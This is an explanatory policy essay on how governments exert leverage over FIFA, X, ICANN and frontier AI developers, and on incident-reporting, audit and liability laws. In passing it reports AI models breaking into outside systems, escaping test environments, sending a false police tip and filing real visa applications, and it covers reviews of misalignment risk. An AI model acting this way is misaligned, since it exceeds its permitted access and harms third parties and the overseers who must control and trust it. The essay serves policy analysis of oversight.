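The charity's best defence is that it is only offsetting the industry's money. This can justify spending a similar amount, but it can't justify misleading advertisements or hidden donors. The industry can use the same defence whenever it is outspent, as Leading the Future was in the fight over Alex Bores's seat in New York.

How the two groups raise and use their money would matter more than how their aims differ. If the charity's $20 million came from a million people giving $20 each, the charity would be expressing a widely held view and its supporters could leave if it misled them, though it still couldn't claim to speak for everyone else. The same would be true of an association of a million small software businesses. Either group could also publish evidence that anyone can check and leave the legislator free to reject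 it. The advertisements are worse because they are meant to make other legislators afraid to disagree, and because voters who see them can't tell what the dispute is about.

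## How states reach an organisation without territory

A state can rarely enforce its laws abroad. A government that wants a foreign company or federation to change its behaviour therefore has to find something within its reach that the organisation needs, such as customers, money or staff. An organisation that operates worldwide has these in many countries, but most of the valuable ones are usually in a few.

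### What a state can take hold of

| Hold | Who can use it | How the organisation can escape |
|---|---|---|
| Place of incorporation | The state whose law created the organisation | Incorporate somewhere else, if the law and its own members allow it |
| Access to customers | Any state that can block sales, though it needs a large market to have much effect | Leave the market, or withhold the product in dispute |
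| Assets and bank accounts | States where the organisation keeps money or property, or whose banks handle its payments | Keep little there, or move it before a court acts |
| Suppliers | States where the suppliers operate | Find another supplier, or stockpile |
| Staff | States where staff live or travel, and states that can have them extradited | Close the office and stop travelling |

A state that controls the place of incorporation can change what an organisation does worldwide. Blocking sales usually changes only what it does locally.

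Brazil used several of these holds against Elon Musk's social network X in 2024. X refused a Supreme Court judge's orders to block certain user accounts. In August it closed its Brazilian office, saying the judge had threatened to arrest its legal representative, and the closure put its staff out of the court's reach. The judge then froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, another Musk business, and ordered internet providers to block X. The service returned in October, after X had blocked the user accounts, named a new legal representative and paid about $5 million in fines. Freezing Starlink's money was harsh on its other shareholders, who had no part in the dispute.

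A government can use any of these forms of leverage without a good reason. In September 2021 Apple and Google removed a voting app made by allies of Alexei Navalny, the jailed Russian opposition leader, after officials threatened to prosecute the companies' employees in Russia.

### FIFA in American and European courts

FIFA is an association under Swiss law with its headquarters in Zurich, so Switzerland has always had the most legal power over it. The United States had less legal power over FIFA but did more with it.

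In May 2015 federal prosecutors in Brooklyn charged 14 football officials and marketing executives with racketeering, wire fraud and money laundering conspiracies (U.S. Department of Justice, *Nine FIFA Officials And Five Corporate Executives Indicted For Racketeering Conspiracy*, 2015). Prosecutors alleged that marketing companies had paid or promised well over $150 million in bribes for television and marketing rights. Swiss police arrested seven of the defendants in Zurich at the Americans' request, and American agents searched the Miami headquarters of CONCACAF, the confederation for North America, Central America and the Caribbean. Later that year prosecutors charged 16 more people (U.S. Department of Justice, *Sixteen Additional FIFA Officials Indicted for Racketeering Conspiracy and Corruption*, 2015).

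The case was legally difficult because most of the defendants were foreigners and many of the bribes concerned South American tournaments. Prosecutors relied on wire fraud, which covers schemes that use American communications or bank transfers. They argued that the officials had used such means to cheat their own federations of honest service. In 2020 a federal appeals court agreed that this was a crime committed in the United States, because the transfers through American banks were central to the scheme. An organisation that takes payments in dollars will find it hard to avoid American jurisdiction, since those payments usually pass through American banks.

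Prosecutors treated FIFA as a victim and did not charge it, but the case still ended Sepp Blatter's 17-year presidency. More than 50 people and companies faced charges, more than 30 pleaded guilty, and victims received at least $201 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *World Cup Bribery Convictions at Risk as US Wins Dismissals* (2026).

Two defendants, Hugo and Mariano Jinkis, avoided extradition from Argentina for more than a decade. The father and son ran Full Play, an Argentine marketing company. But in August 2026 they admitted paying bribes and agreed to pay $50 million, and prosecutors will drop all charges against them in 2027, according to Perfil's *Los Jinkis pagarán 50 millones de dólares para evitar la cárcel* (2026).

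The American government has since given up some of this leverage. In May 2026 a judge dismissed the convictions of Full Play and a former Fox executive because the Justice Department said that the prosecution no longer fitted its priorities. At least four other defendants have asked for the same treatment. Bloomberg Government notes that the Department changed its position in December 2025, a month after FIFA's president, Gianni Infantino, visited the White House and days after FIFA gave President Trump its first peace prize. The timing doesn't prove that the visit or the prize caused the change. But a state has this leverage only while its government is willing to prosecute, and an organisation may be able to weaken that willingness by befriending the country's leaders.

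The European Union has reached FIFA through competition law. In 2021 twelve leading clubs announced a breakaway competition, the Super League, and FIFA and its European counterpart, UEFA, threatened to ban the clubs and their players. The company behind the competition sued in Madrid, and the Spanish court asked the EU's Court of Justice how to apply European law. In December 2023 the Court held that competition law covers FIFA and UEFA when they organise and sell tournaments. They may require new competitions to get their approval, but only under criteria that are transparent, objective, non-discriminatory and proportionate. Their rules at the time had no such criteria and were therefore unlawful. The Court did not order them to approve the Super League, most of whose clubs had abandoned it within days of the announcement.

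FIFA was also protected by its requirement that clubs take disputes to the Court of Arbitration for Sport in Lausanne. Only a Swiss court could review the arbitrators' decisions, and it did not have to apply EU law because Switzerland is outside the EU. RFC Seraing, a small Belgian club, challenged this arrangement after FIFA fined it and banned it from signing players for selling investors a stake in players' future transfer fees. In August 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that when a dispute concerns sport as a business in the EU, courts in EU countries must be able to check the arbitration award against the basic principles of EU law, including competition law. National courts must set aside any rule that prevents them from doing so.

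FIFA still writes the rules of its competitions, but it must now be ready to defend them in the courts of any EU country. It could avoid this only by giving up European football, where most of the money is. This form of control is very slow, though. Seraing waited about ten years after the sanction for the right to have a Belgian court review it, and the ruling didn't decide whether FIFA's rule was lawful.

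### ICANN and the sale of .org

ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, coordinates the internet's naming system. It decides, for example, which organisation runs the registry of all addresses ending in .org. It cannot arrest or fine anyone, but a registry that loses its ICANN contract loses its business.

In November 2019 the Internet Society, a nonprofit, agreed to sell the .org registry to Ethos Capital, a private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. About ten million addresses ended in .org. Many belonged to charities, which feared that the sale would bring higher prices and pressure to censor. ICANN's contract with the registry allowed ICANN to refuse a change of control.

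ICANN is a nonprofit corporation under Californian law, so California's attorney general supervises it to make sure that it serves its stated public purposes. Xavier Becerra, who held that office, asked ICANN for documents in January 2020. On 15 April he urged it to reject the sale and said that his office would take whatever action was necessary to protect the nonprofit community. ICANN's board refused consent on 30 April. It objected to replacing a nonprofit owner with one that had to serve investors, and to the $360 million of debt that the registry would carry.

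The letter may not have been decisive, because charities and members of Congress had also campaigned against the sale. But the board discussed the letter in its published reasons, and the letter came from the one official who could have sued ICANN for neglecting its charitable purpose. A charity in Kenya with a .org address benefited, although Kenya had no say. If California had favoured the sale, Kenya could have done little to stop it.

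### Which holds work on AI developers

Most of the leading developers are American companies, so American governments have the most power over them. Musk moved the incorporation of Tesla and SpaceX from Delaware to Texas in 2024, after a Delaware judge struck down his pay at Tesla. The companies were no longer under Delaware's corporate law, but they remained under federal law. California's attorney general supervises OpenAI's nonprofit parent under the same kind of power that Becerra used on ICANN, and in 2025 he obtained OpenAI's promise to stay in the state.

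Developers also depend on a few suppliers. Nvidia designs most of their chips in California, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and the most advanced chip factories need machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build. In principle, this gives Taiwan and the Netherlands leverage over developers that most larger countries lack, but neither could easily cut off a single developer without harming the whole chip industry, including its own companies.

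Prosecuting staff gives states less leverage over AI developers than it did over FIFA. Bribery is a crime, but releasing a model after too little testing often isn't, so a government may have no grounds to prosecute the engineers responsible.

Chesterman concludes that state authority no longer matches the sources of power that matter most, because developers have power over what gets built. He had argued in *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) that the most important divide in AI may be between public and private rather than between East and West or North and South. He also sees a severe mismatch between those who have the leverage to govern AI and those who have an interest in doing so.

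Chesterman is right about capability, since no government can currently build a leading model itself or fully evaluate one without the developer's help. But a Kenyan official would probably think the divide between states matters at least as much, because the United States has nearly all the leverage over OpenAI and Kenya has almost none. Chesterman's mismatch between leverage and interest describes this situation better than his divide between public and private.

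### What the European Union can do

The EU has none of the most advanced AI developers, so it relies on controlling their access to its customers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, wherever the developer has its headquarters. Developers outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. This gives the Commission a contact within the EU, whereas Brazil lost its local contact for a time when X closed its office there.

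Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes powers that escalate:

1. **Information.** The Office can demand technical documents, summaries of training data and other records.
2. **Evaluation.** If the documents are not enough, or it needs to investigate a large-scale risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts. The European Commission's text of *Article 92* allows it to request access to source code. Draft procedural rules would add the model's weights and the computers that host it, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*.
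3. **Measures.** Under *Article 93* the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk, restrict sales of a model, or withdraw or recall it. A developer can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

The Act calls these measures requests, but a developer can be fined for ignoring one, giving misleading information or refusing access to its model. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 101*, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

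When a fine is based on worldwide turnover, the size of the market imposing it matters a great deal. Suppose a developer earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU. The maximum fine would equal 15% of a year's European sales, which is a large sum but much less than the cost of leaving. If a country that provided 0.2% of the developer's revenue copied the rule, its maximum fine would equal fifteen years of local sales. The developer would probably leave, so the country could not credibly threaten the fine.

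The Commission's powers had some effect before they began. For months, it asked Anthropic for access to its Mythos model, while OpenAI offered access to its own new model. According to IAPP, a Commission spokesperson warned that it would ensure access to Mythos if needed once its powers started in August. Anthropic agreed to provide access in June. It might have done so anyway, but it had good reason to want to choose the terms itself.

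Regulators lack expertise more than they lack legal power. Agence Europe reported before August that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Christoph cites a recommendation that the Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission can bring in outside experts, but few people are qualified to test the most capable models.

### The planned investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI

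In August the Commission sent its first requests for information to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). It had a specific reason to ask, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already disclosed break-ins by their models during testing. OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

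Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. These included questions about whether the companies test models in environments the models can't escape. The Commission also asked whether the attacks had hit any organisations in the EU.

As of 6 December, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic, and said only that it was assessing their replies. Bloomberg's sources expected proceedings as early as December, though the decision could slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

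The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Because the incidents happened during tests, some lawyers think the Commission can't act on them. The Commission's best answer is probably Article 55, which requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. If a company already sells models in the EU, the Commission can argue that poor containment shows the company failed in that duty. No court has yet decided which provision prevails.

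If the exemption prevails, the EU will have much more control over what developers sell than over what they do in their laboratories. This would be a serious gap because a model that escapes its test environment can do damage in Europe even if it was never for sale there.

### The threat to leave or withhold products

Access to customers gives a state no hold if the company would sooner do without them. Companies often say that they would. There seems to be no systematic count of how often they follow through, but some of the best-known cases since 2014 give an idea:

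| Company and place | What the company said or did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Australia, 2021 | Threatened to withdraw its search engine over a law on paying publishers | Stayed |
| Meta, EU, 2022 | Said it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram over limits on data transfers | Stayed |
| WhatsApp and Signal, Britain, 2023 | Said they would sooner lose the market than weaken their encryption | Stayed |
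| Google News, Spain, 2014 | Closed over a law on paying publishers | Returned in 2022, after Spain changed the law |
| Meta's Threads, EU, 2023 | Launched elsewhere in July without the EU | Arrived in December |
| Anthropic's Claude app, EU | Launched in the United States and Britain in July 2023 | Arrived in May 2024 |
| Apple's AI features for iPhones, EU | Launched in the United States in October 2024 | Arrived about five months later |
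| Meta's Llama models that handle images, EU, 2024 | Released with a licence that excluded users in the EU | EU developers had to use other models |

With OpenAI's brief threat to leave the EU in 2023, this makes four disputes in which companies threatened to withdraw their main product from a rich market, and none did. They were much more willing to delay a new product or close a side product, as Meta also did when it blocked news in Canada. These are famous cases, not a representative sample, and a company that quietly decides never to launch in a small country wouldn't appear among them.

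The count also understates what threats achieve, because a threat that wins a concession never has to be carried out. Britain passed its law with the disputed power over encrypted messages, but ministers said they would not use the power until it was technically feasible. Australia amended its law before passing it.

Withholding a new product is the more serious problem for regulators because the company loses little and voters are annoyed. When the rule concerns safety, the regulator may want some delay, since it allows time for testing. But a regulator would find a delay in security tools much harder to tolerate than Europe's five-month wait for Threads. If a developer offers American but not European power companies a model that finds software flaws, the European companies may be left with flaws that attackers can find using similar models.

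A developer may not need to make threats if its home government will make them instead. After the Commission fined Google $1 billion in July 2026 under a different law, Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs on the EU, The Next Web reports. Tariffs would fall on European carmakers and farmers who have nothing to do with AI. The threat of tariffs seems a bigger obstacle to enforcement than the prospect of OpenAI giving up several hundred million potential customers.

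### States without a large market or a home developer

Smaller states are more exposed to decisions made by both the American government and American AI companies. After the government used export controls in June to take two Anthropic models off the market, Ross Douthat wrote in *American AI dominance is going to create new issues for sovereignty* (The Straits Times, 2026) that the United States would control the "on-off switch" for any economy that ran on American models. He thinks European technology and open models might still preserve some independence.

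A small state can start by enforcing the laws it already has. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. OpenAI restored it four weeks later with a notice about how it used personal data, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training. Italy had an advantage that Kenya wouldn't have, because it was enforcing an EU law that regulators in other member states might also have enforced.

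That suggests copying another government's rule. A company that already prepares a safety report for the EU can send it to Kenya at almost no cost, so it has little reason to leave over such a request. The drawback is that Kenya gets a rule written for Europeans, which may not cover what Kenyans worry about most. Neighbouring countries could also act together. Ten countries that each provide 0.5% of a developer's revenue would together provide 5%, and could credibly threaten a fine that none of them could threaten alone. But each member would be tempted to make its own deal with the developer in return for a data centre.

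Some states want their own AI. *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (Srivastava and Bullock, 2024) quotes the Indian government's determination to have "our own sovereign AI" and a French commission's warning about one-way dependence on other countries. It argues that states seek control over AI companies but also depend on them in order to govern. Nvidia, for instance, promotes its chips as the way to build sovereign AI, so a country that stops depending on OpenAI may come to depend on Nvidia. A model that anyone can download offers more protection, because nobody can withdraw a copy that a government already has.

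A government can't use these methods if it doesn't know what has happened. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), OpenAI learned of this in August but didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September, through a public mailbox. A poorer country without Australia's close ties to the United States might not have found out at all.

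### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027 and wants the group to adopt a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office says the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

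The choice of forum is the proposal's main strength. The G20 includes the United States, China and the EU, which together have the most leverage over every leading developer, and the African Union also has a seat. Earlier efforts had much narrower membership. Chesterman cites a 2024 United Nations estimate that only the G7 members had joined all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, and that a hundred or more states had joined none.

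An agreement that humans should keep control of AI would add little by itself, since developers already say they want this and the hard part is deciding what it requires. An agreement on disclosure could add much more. California's law requires developers to report serious incidents to the state. A compact could commit the government that receives such a report to warn any country whose systems were affected within days. Australia would then have had a second way to learn of the Medicare incident, and a country with no means of influencing OpenAI could rely on a government that has several.

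Chesterman would probably expect less. He argues that major changes in international institutions have needed a crisis, such as the world wars that led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. He allows that faster action is sometimes possible, citing the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer. The treaty required its members to restrict trade in the harmful chemicals with countries that stayed out, so those countries lost customers and suppliers.

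Under a similar clause in the Manchester Compact, members would refuse to buy models from developers that don't disclose incidents. This would give states too small to make the threat alone the backing of the G20's combined market. Britain hasn't proposed anything like this, and the United States would be unlikely to accept it while Trump is threatening tariffs over European fines. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, so Britain may be asking other governments for commitments that its own law doesn't yet contain.

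## Legal duties to publish, submit to audit and pay for harm

Once a government has power over a developer, it has to decide what to require. It could write detailed technical rules, but most of the people who could judge them work for the developers. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have instead concentrated on making developers disclose what they know. Courts can also make developers pay for harm their models cause.

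These tools help in different ways when a company knows more than its regulator. If a developer has to publish its safety framework, employees, journalists and rivals can notice when it breaks its own promises. An attorney general doesn't need to know which safety tests are best to see that a company skipped one it had promised to run. Incident reports supply facts that outsiders could hardly get otherwise, such as how an AI agent got out of its test environment. Auditors check from inside the company whether its published account is true. Liability requires the least knowledge from the regulator, because a developer that must pay for harm has a reason to find the cheapest way to prevent it, even if no official knows what that is.

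The tools also depend on each other. Victims can't sue over an incident they never hear about, and a published promise is worth little if nobody can check it.

### The American state laws and the EU's duties

Like California's law, the New York and Illinois laws apply only above 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of their duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold today, but analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The laws cover developers based anywhere if people in the state can use their models.

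| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | All general-purpose models, with stricter duties above 10²⁵ operations |
| Safety framework | Publish and follow | Publish and follow | Publish and follow, from 2028 | Give one to the AI Office, under the code of practice |
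| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 | No annual audit, but the code usually expects outside evaluators |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay", which the code sets at 2 to 15 days |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
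| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits a year later | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

New York and Illinois share California's 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents that put someone in imminent danger. In each state, only the attorney general can seek the main fines. The New York and Illinois laws create no right for private parties to sue, but California's allows lawsuits over its protections for employees who report dangers.

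California's central requirement is that a large developer "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). The company can be fined for breaking its own rules, so a voluntary promise becomes a legal duty. New York's framework duties are very similar, though not identical as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes them. In California, a developer must describe how it "approaches" each risk, while under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* it must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A New York court could read that as requiring more.

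Large developers must also send each state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries may be the only information a state gets about a model the company hasn't released. California and Illinois protect employees who work on these risks and report a danger. New York's law has no such provision, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). This omission is serious because employees are often the first to know that a company isn't following its published framework.

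The EU's duties cover more developers and more subjects. Every maker of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give other companies the information they need to build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and its developer must also test it, assess and reduce that risk, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The code of practice sets the reporting deadlines: two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

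### Incidents the state laws miss

The reporting duties in the three states cover very little of what has gone wrong so far. Theft of a model's weights, or loss of control over a model, counts as a "critical safety incident" only if someone dies or is injured. Other incidents count only if a catastrophic risk causes actual harm, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

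When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California officials said the breach fell below the state's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper by the research group GovAI. OpenAI did notify the EU, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers share lessons with each other. GovAI wants mandatory reports to cover near misses and anything a model does during training, testing or internal use. This seems right, because near misses are far more common than catastrophes and officials can learn from them before anyone is hurt.

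Shortening the reporting deadline has a limited effect because the deadline runs only from when the developer discovers the incident. In July 2026, an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, recounts that Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. Even if the state laws had covered the incident, a 72-hour deadline would have cut a few days at most from a delay of more than two months. Developers that monitor their models less closely will also find fewer incidents to report. GovAI therefore favours specifying which records developers must preserve, and legislators could go further by requiring monitoring.

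Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how easily a company can miss incidents even when it is looking for them. In July, the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into other organisations' systems. The search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth break-in, from January. Staff found these in August, partly because they were preparing files for outside review by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

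### The federal reporting duty

On 8 October 2026, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's website. Hoefer explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but found and used the real one when the copy failed to load. The department processed none of the applications.

The next day President Trump's Super Intelligence Force announced that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy any harm. It described this as a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, Aydogan reports, but named no penalty or means of enforcement. At its first formal meeting on 15 October, it put Emil Michael in charge of building the reporting system. Michael was the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Defense Department. *Super Intelligence Force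 starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the meeting discussed no new laws or rules. A day later three federal agencies published explicitly voluntary guidance on handling incidents.

A task force can't create a legal duty just by announcing one. The government might be able to base a duty on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information needed for national defence. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* describes how President Biden's administration used the Act to make developers report safety test results from January 2024. A year later, Trump revoked Biden's order requiring these reports. Without a legal basis for the duty, a developer that didn't report would risk angering the administration and perhaps losing government contracts, but it wouldn't risk a fine.

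The voluntary guidance is better designed than the compulsory state rules. It covers any case where an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside is affected, and it recommends that companies also share near misses. The visa applications would probably count. New York can accept federal guidance in place of its own reporting rules if the guidance is at least as strict. A developer that chose this route would break New York law if it failed to follow the guidance, so a state could make a voluntary federal standard binding on the companies that opted into it.

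In mid-November the task force changed its approach and advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months for companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from the software company Emergent. Officials thought the existing standards for taking action might be discouraging companies from sharing information.

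Hoefer points out that a candid report explains what failed, what the engineers knew and when they knew it, which is also what a plaintiff or prosecutor would most like to have. American aviation has dealt with a similar problem since 1976. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, though the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. NASA gets around 100,000 reports a year.

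The task force's advice gives AI developers much less certainty than pilots have. Each agency can decide whether to follow it, and it doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. The state laws exempt incident reports from public records requests, but a court can still order a developer to hand over its own copy. To encourage candour, Congress could protect the report itself while leaving victims free to prove their case with other evidence.

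### What METR could and could not establish

No American law yet requires an outside audit of a frontier developer. The best recent evidence about what such an audit might achieve comes from reviews that Anthropic invited. In August 2026 the company published a report arguing that in July there had been a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers don't want. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

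Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but they thought so mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They had also read an internal version of the report, and examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from the published evidence.

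Readers couldn't have learned this from the public report, so the review added to what publication alone provided. But Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. They could judge whether the company's evidence supported its conclusions, but not whether that evidence was complete. Anthropic could also have redacted or vetoed the review, although it did neither.

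METR had much more access for two documents it published in November, both about AI that does AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This disagreement matters because the American laws let developers set their own thresholds and decide whether a model has reached them.

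The companion document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows a drawback of deeper access. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers. METR had secured the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing and roughly what it covers, but they have to trust METR about the rest, whereas a regulator with access to the full evidence would not.

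### Audits in Illinois

An earlier draft of California's SB 53, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed the provision. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor sees unredacted documents, but the developer may keep the documents on its premises and forbid note-taking. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

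The law has two weak points. As written, it entitles the attorney general only to a redacted copy of the auditor's report, so the state may see little more than the public does unless it sues. The auditor must check whether the developer complied with the law and with its own framework, but need not assess whether the framework is adequate.

This creates a risk of paper compliance, in which a developer promises little, documents it thoroughly and passes every audit. Making promises enforceable also gives developers a reason to promise less. In February 2026, the month after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training unilaterally. The law probably wasn't the main reason, because the company blamed competition and the maximum fine is small, but a cautious lawyer would now advise any developer to avoid firm commitments. Legislators could prevent this by setting minimum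 requirements for every framework, such as tests for particular dangers, but they would then have to keep those requirements up to date, which they had hoped to avoid.

Critics also doubt that an auditor will be honest about the company that pays it. Illinois bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bans payments that depend on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses the auditor, so an auditor that wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient.

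An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that who chooses and pays an auditor matters a great deal. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 factories that had to commission pollution audits. Normally each factory chose and paid its auditor, and auditors routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really above. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was breaking the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

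An AI audit would be harder to recheck than a smoke measurement, because judging whether a model is safe is much harder than measuring smoke. But assigning auditors and paying them from a common fund would be simple. Illinois already charges large developers a fee to cover the cost of running the law, and could collect the money for auditors in the same way.

It would first need enough auditors to assign. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, point out that the law creates no licence or register for auditors and no body to discipline bad ones. They co-founded a company that sells AI assurance, so they have an interest in such a profession developing, but they are right about the gap. Accounting firms know how to audit but lack expertise in frontier models, while specialist evaluators have the reverse problem. The Malackowskis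 also say the law rules out evaluators with research ties to a developer, but the text forbids only financial interests.

### How large a fine has to be

A fine deters a company only if the expected fine, which is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds what the company gains by breaking the rule. For example, if a developer gains 1% of one week's revenue by skipping a test it had promised to run and releasing a model slightly sooner, the expected fine must exceed that amount to deter it.

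| | Developer with revenue of $500 million a year | Developer with revenue of $50 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from skipping the test | $96,000 | $9.6 million |
| $1 million fine as a share of yearly revenue | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| Chance of a $1 million fine needed to deter | About 10% | Even certainty isn't enough |
| Fine of 3% of turnover | $15 million | $1.5 billion |
| Chance of a 3% fine needed to deter | About 0.6% | About 0.6% |

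A $1 million fine might well restrain the smaller developer, but the larger one earns that much in under eleven minutes. The EU's fine works equally well on both because it grows with the company. The €15 million alternative would raise the smaller developer's maximum slightly above $15 million.

New York's original bill would have come closer to deterring the larger developer. It allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. In this example, a $30 million fine would deter the developer if it expected to pay about a third of the time. The current maximum of $3 million would not deter it. New York and Illinois also forbid large developers to operate in the state without filing a disclosure statement, but the specific penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000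 a year.

These are maximum fines, and regulators usually impose less. But a company that breaks its published framework also risks bad publicity, and the attorney general might be able to penalise several violations separately. Anthropic filed in October for a stock market listing. Once a developer is listed, shareholders can sue it for false statements that inflated the share price, and their losses could far exceed any fine in the state laws. Such lawsuits help against a developer that lies about its safety work, but much less against one that promises little and tells the truth. A state that wants its fines to matter to the largest companies should set the maximum as a share of revenue.

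### Liability for what a model does

Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million and reduces by one percentage point the chance of an accident that would do $500 million of damage. It prevents $5 million of expected harm, so it is worth having. A developer will buy it if it would have to pay for the accident, but not if it expects someone else to pay.

Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks have argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules. But it is unclear what existing law requires, because courts have few precedents on how careful a developer must be, or on how to divide responsibility between the developer and a customer who instructed the model. To prove negligence, victims also have to show what the developer should have done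 differently, and most of the evidence is in the developer's files. Published frameworks and audit reports could help victims, since a court might treat a broken safety promise as evidence of carelessness.

State governments are now testing existing law. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida had sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. They also allege that it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states. It also faces more than a dozen private suits.

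States usually bring claims of this kind under consumer-protection laws, which often allow a separate penalty for each person deceived. A penalty of $2,500 for each of 100,000 users would come to $250 million, far more than the maximum under SB 53. Judges rarely award the most they can, and OpenAI may win. But older laws written without AI in mind could be a greater threat to a large developer than the new ones.

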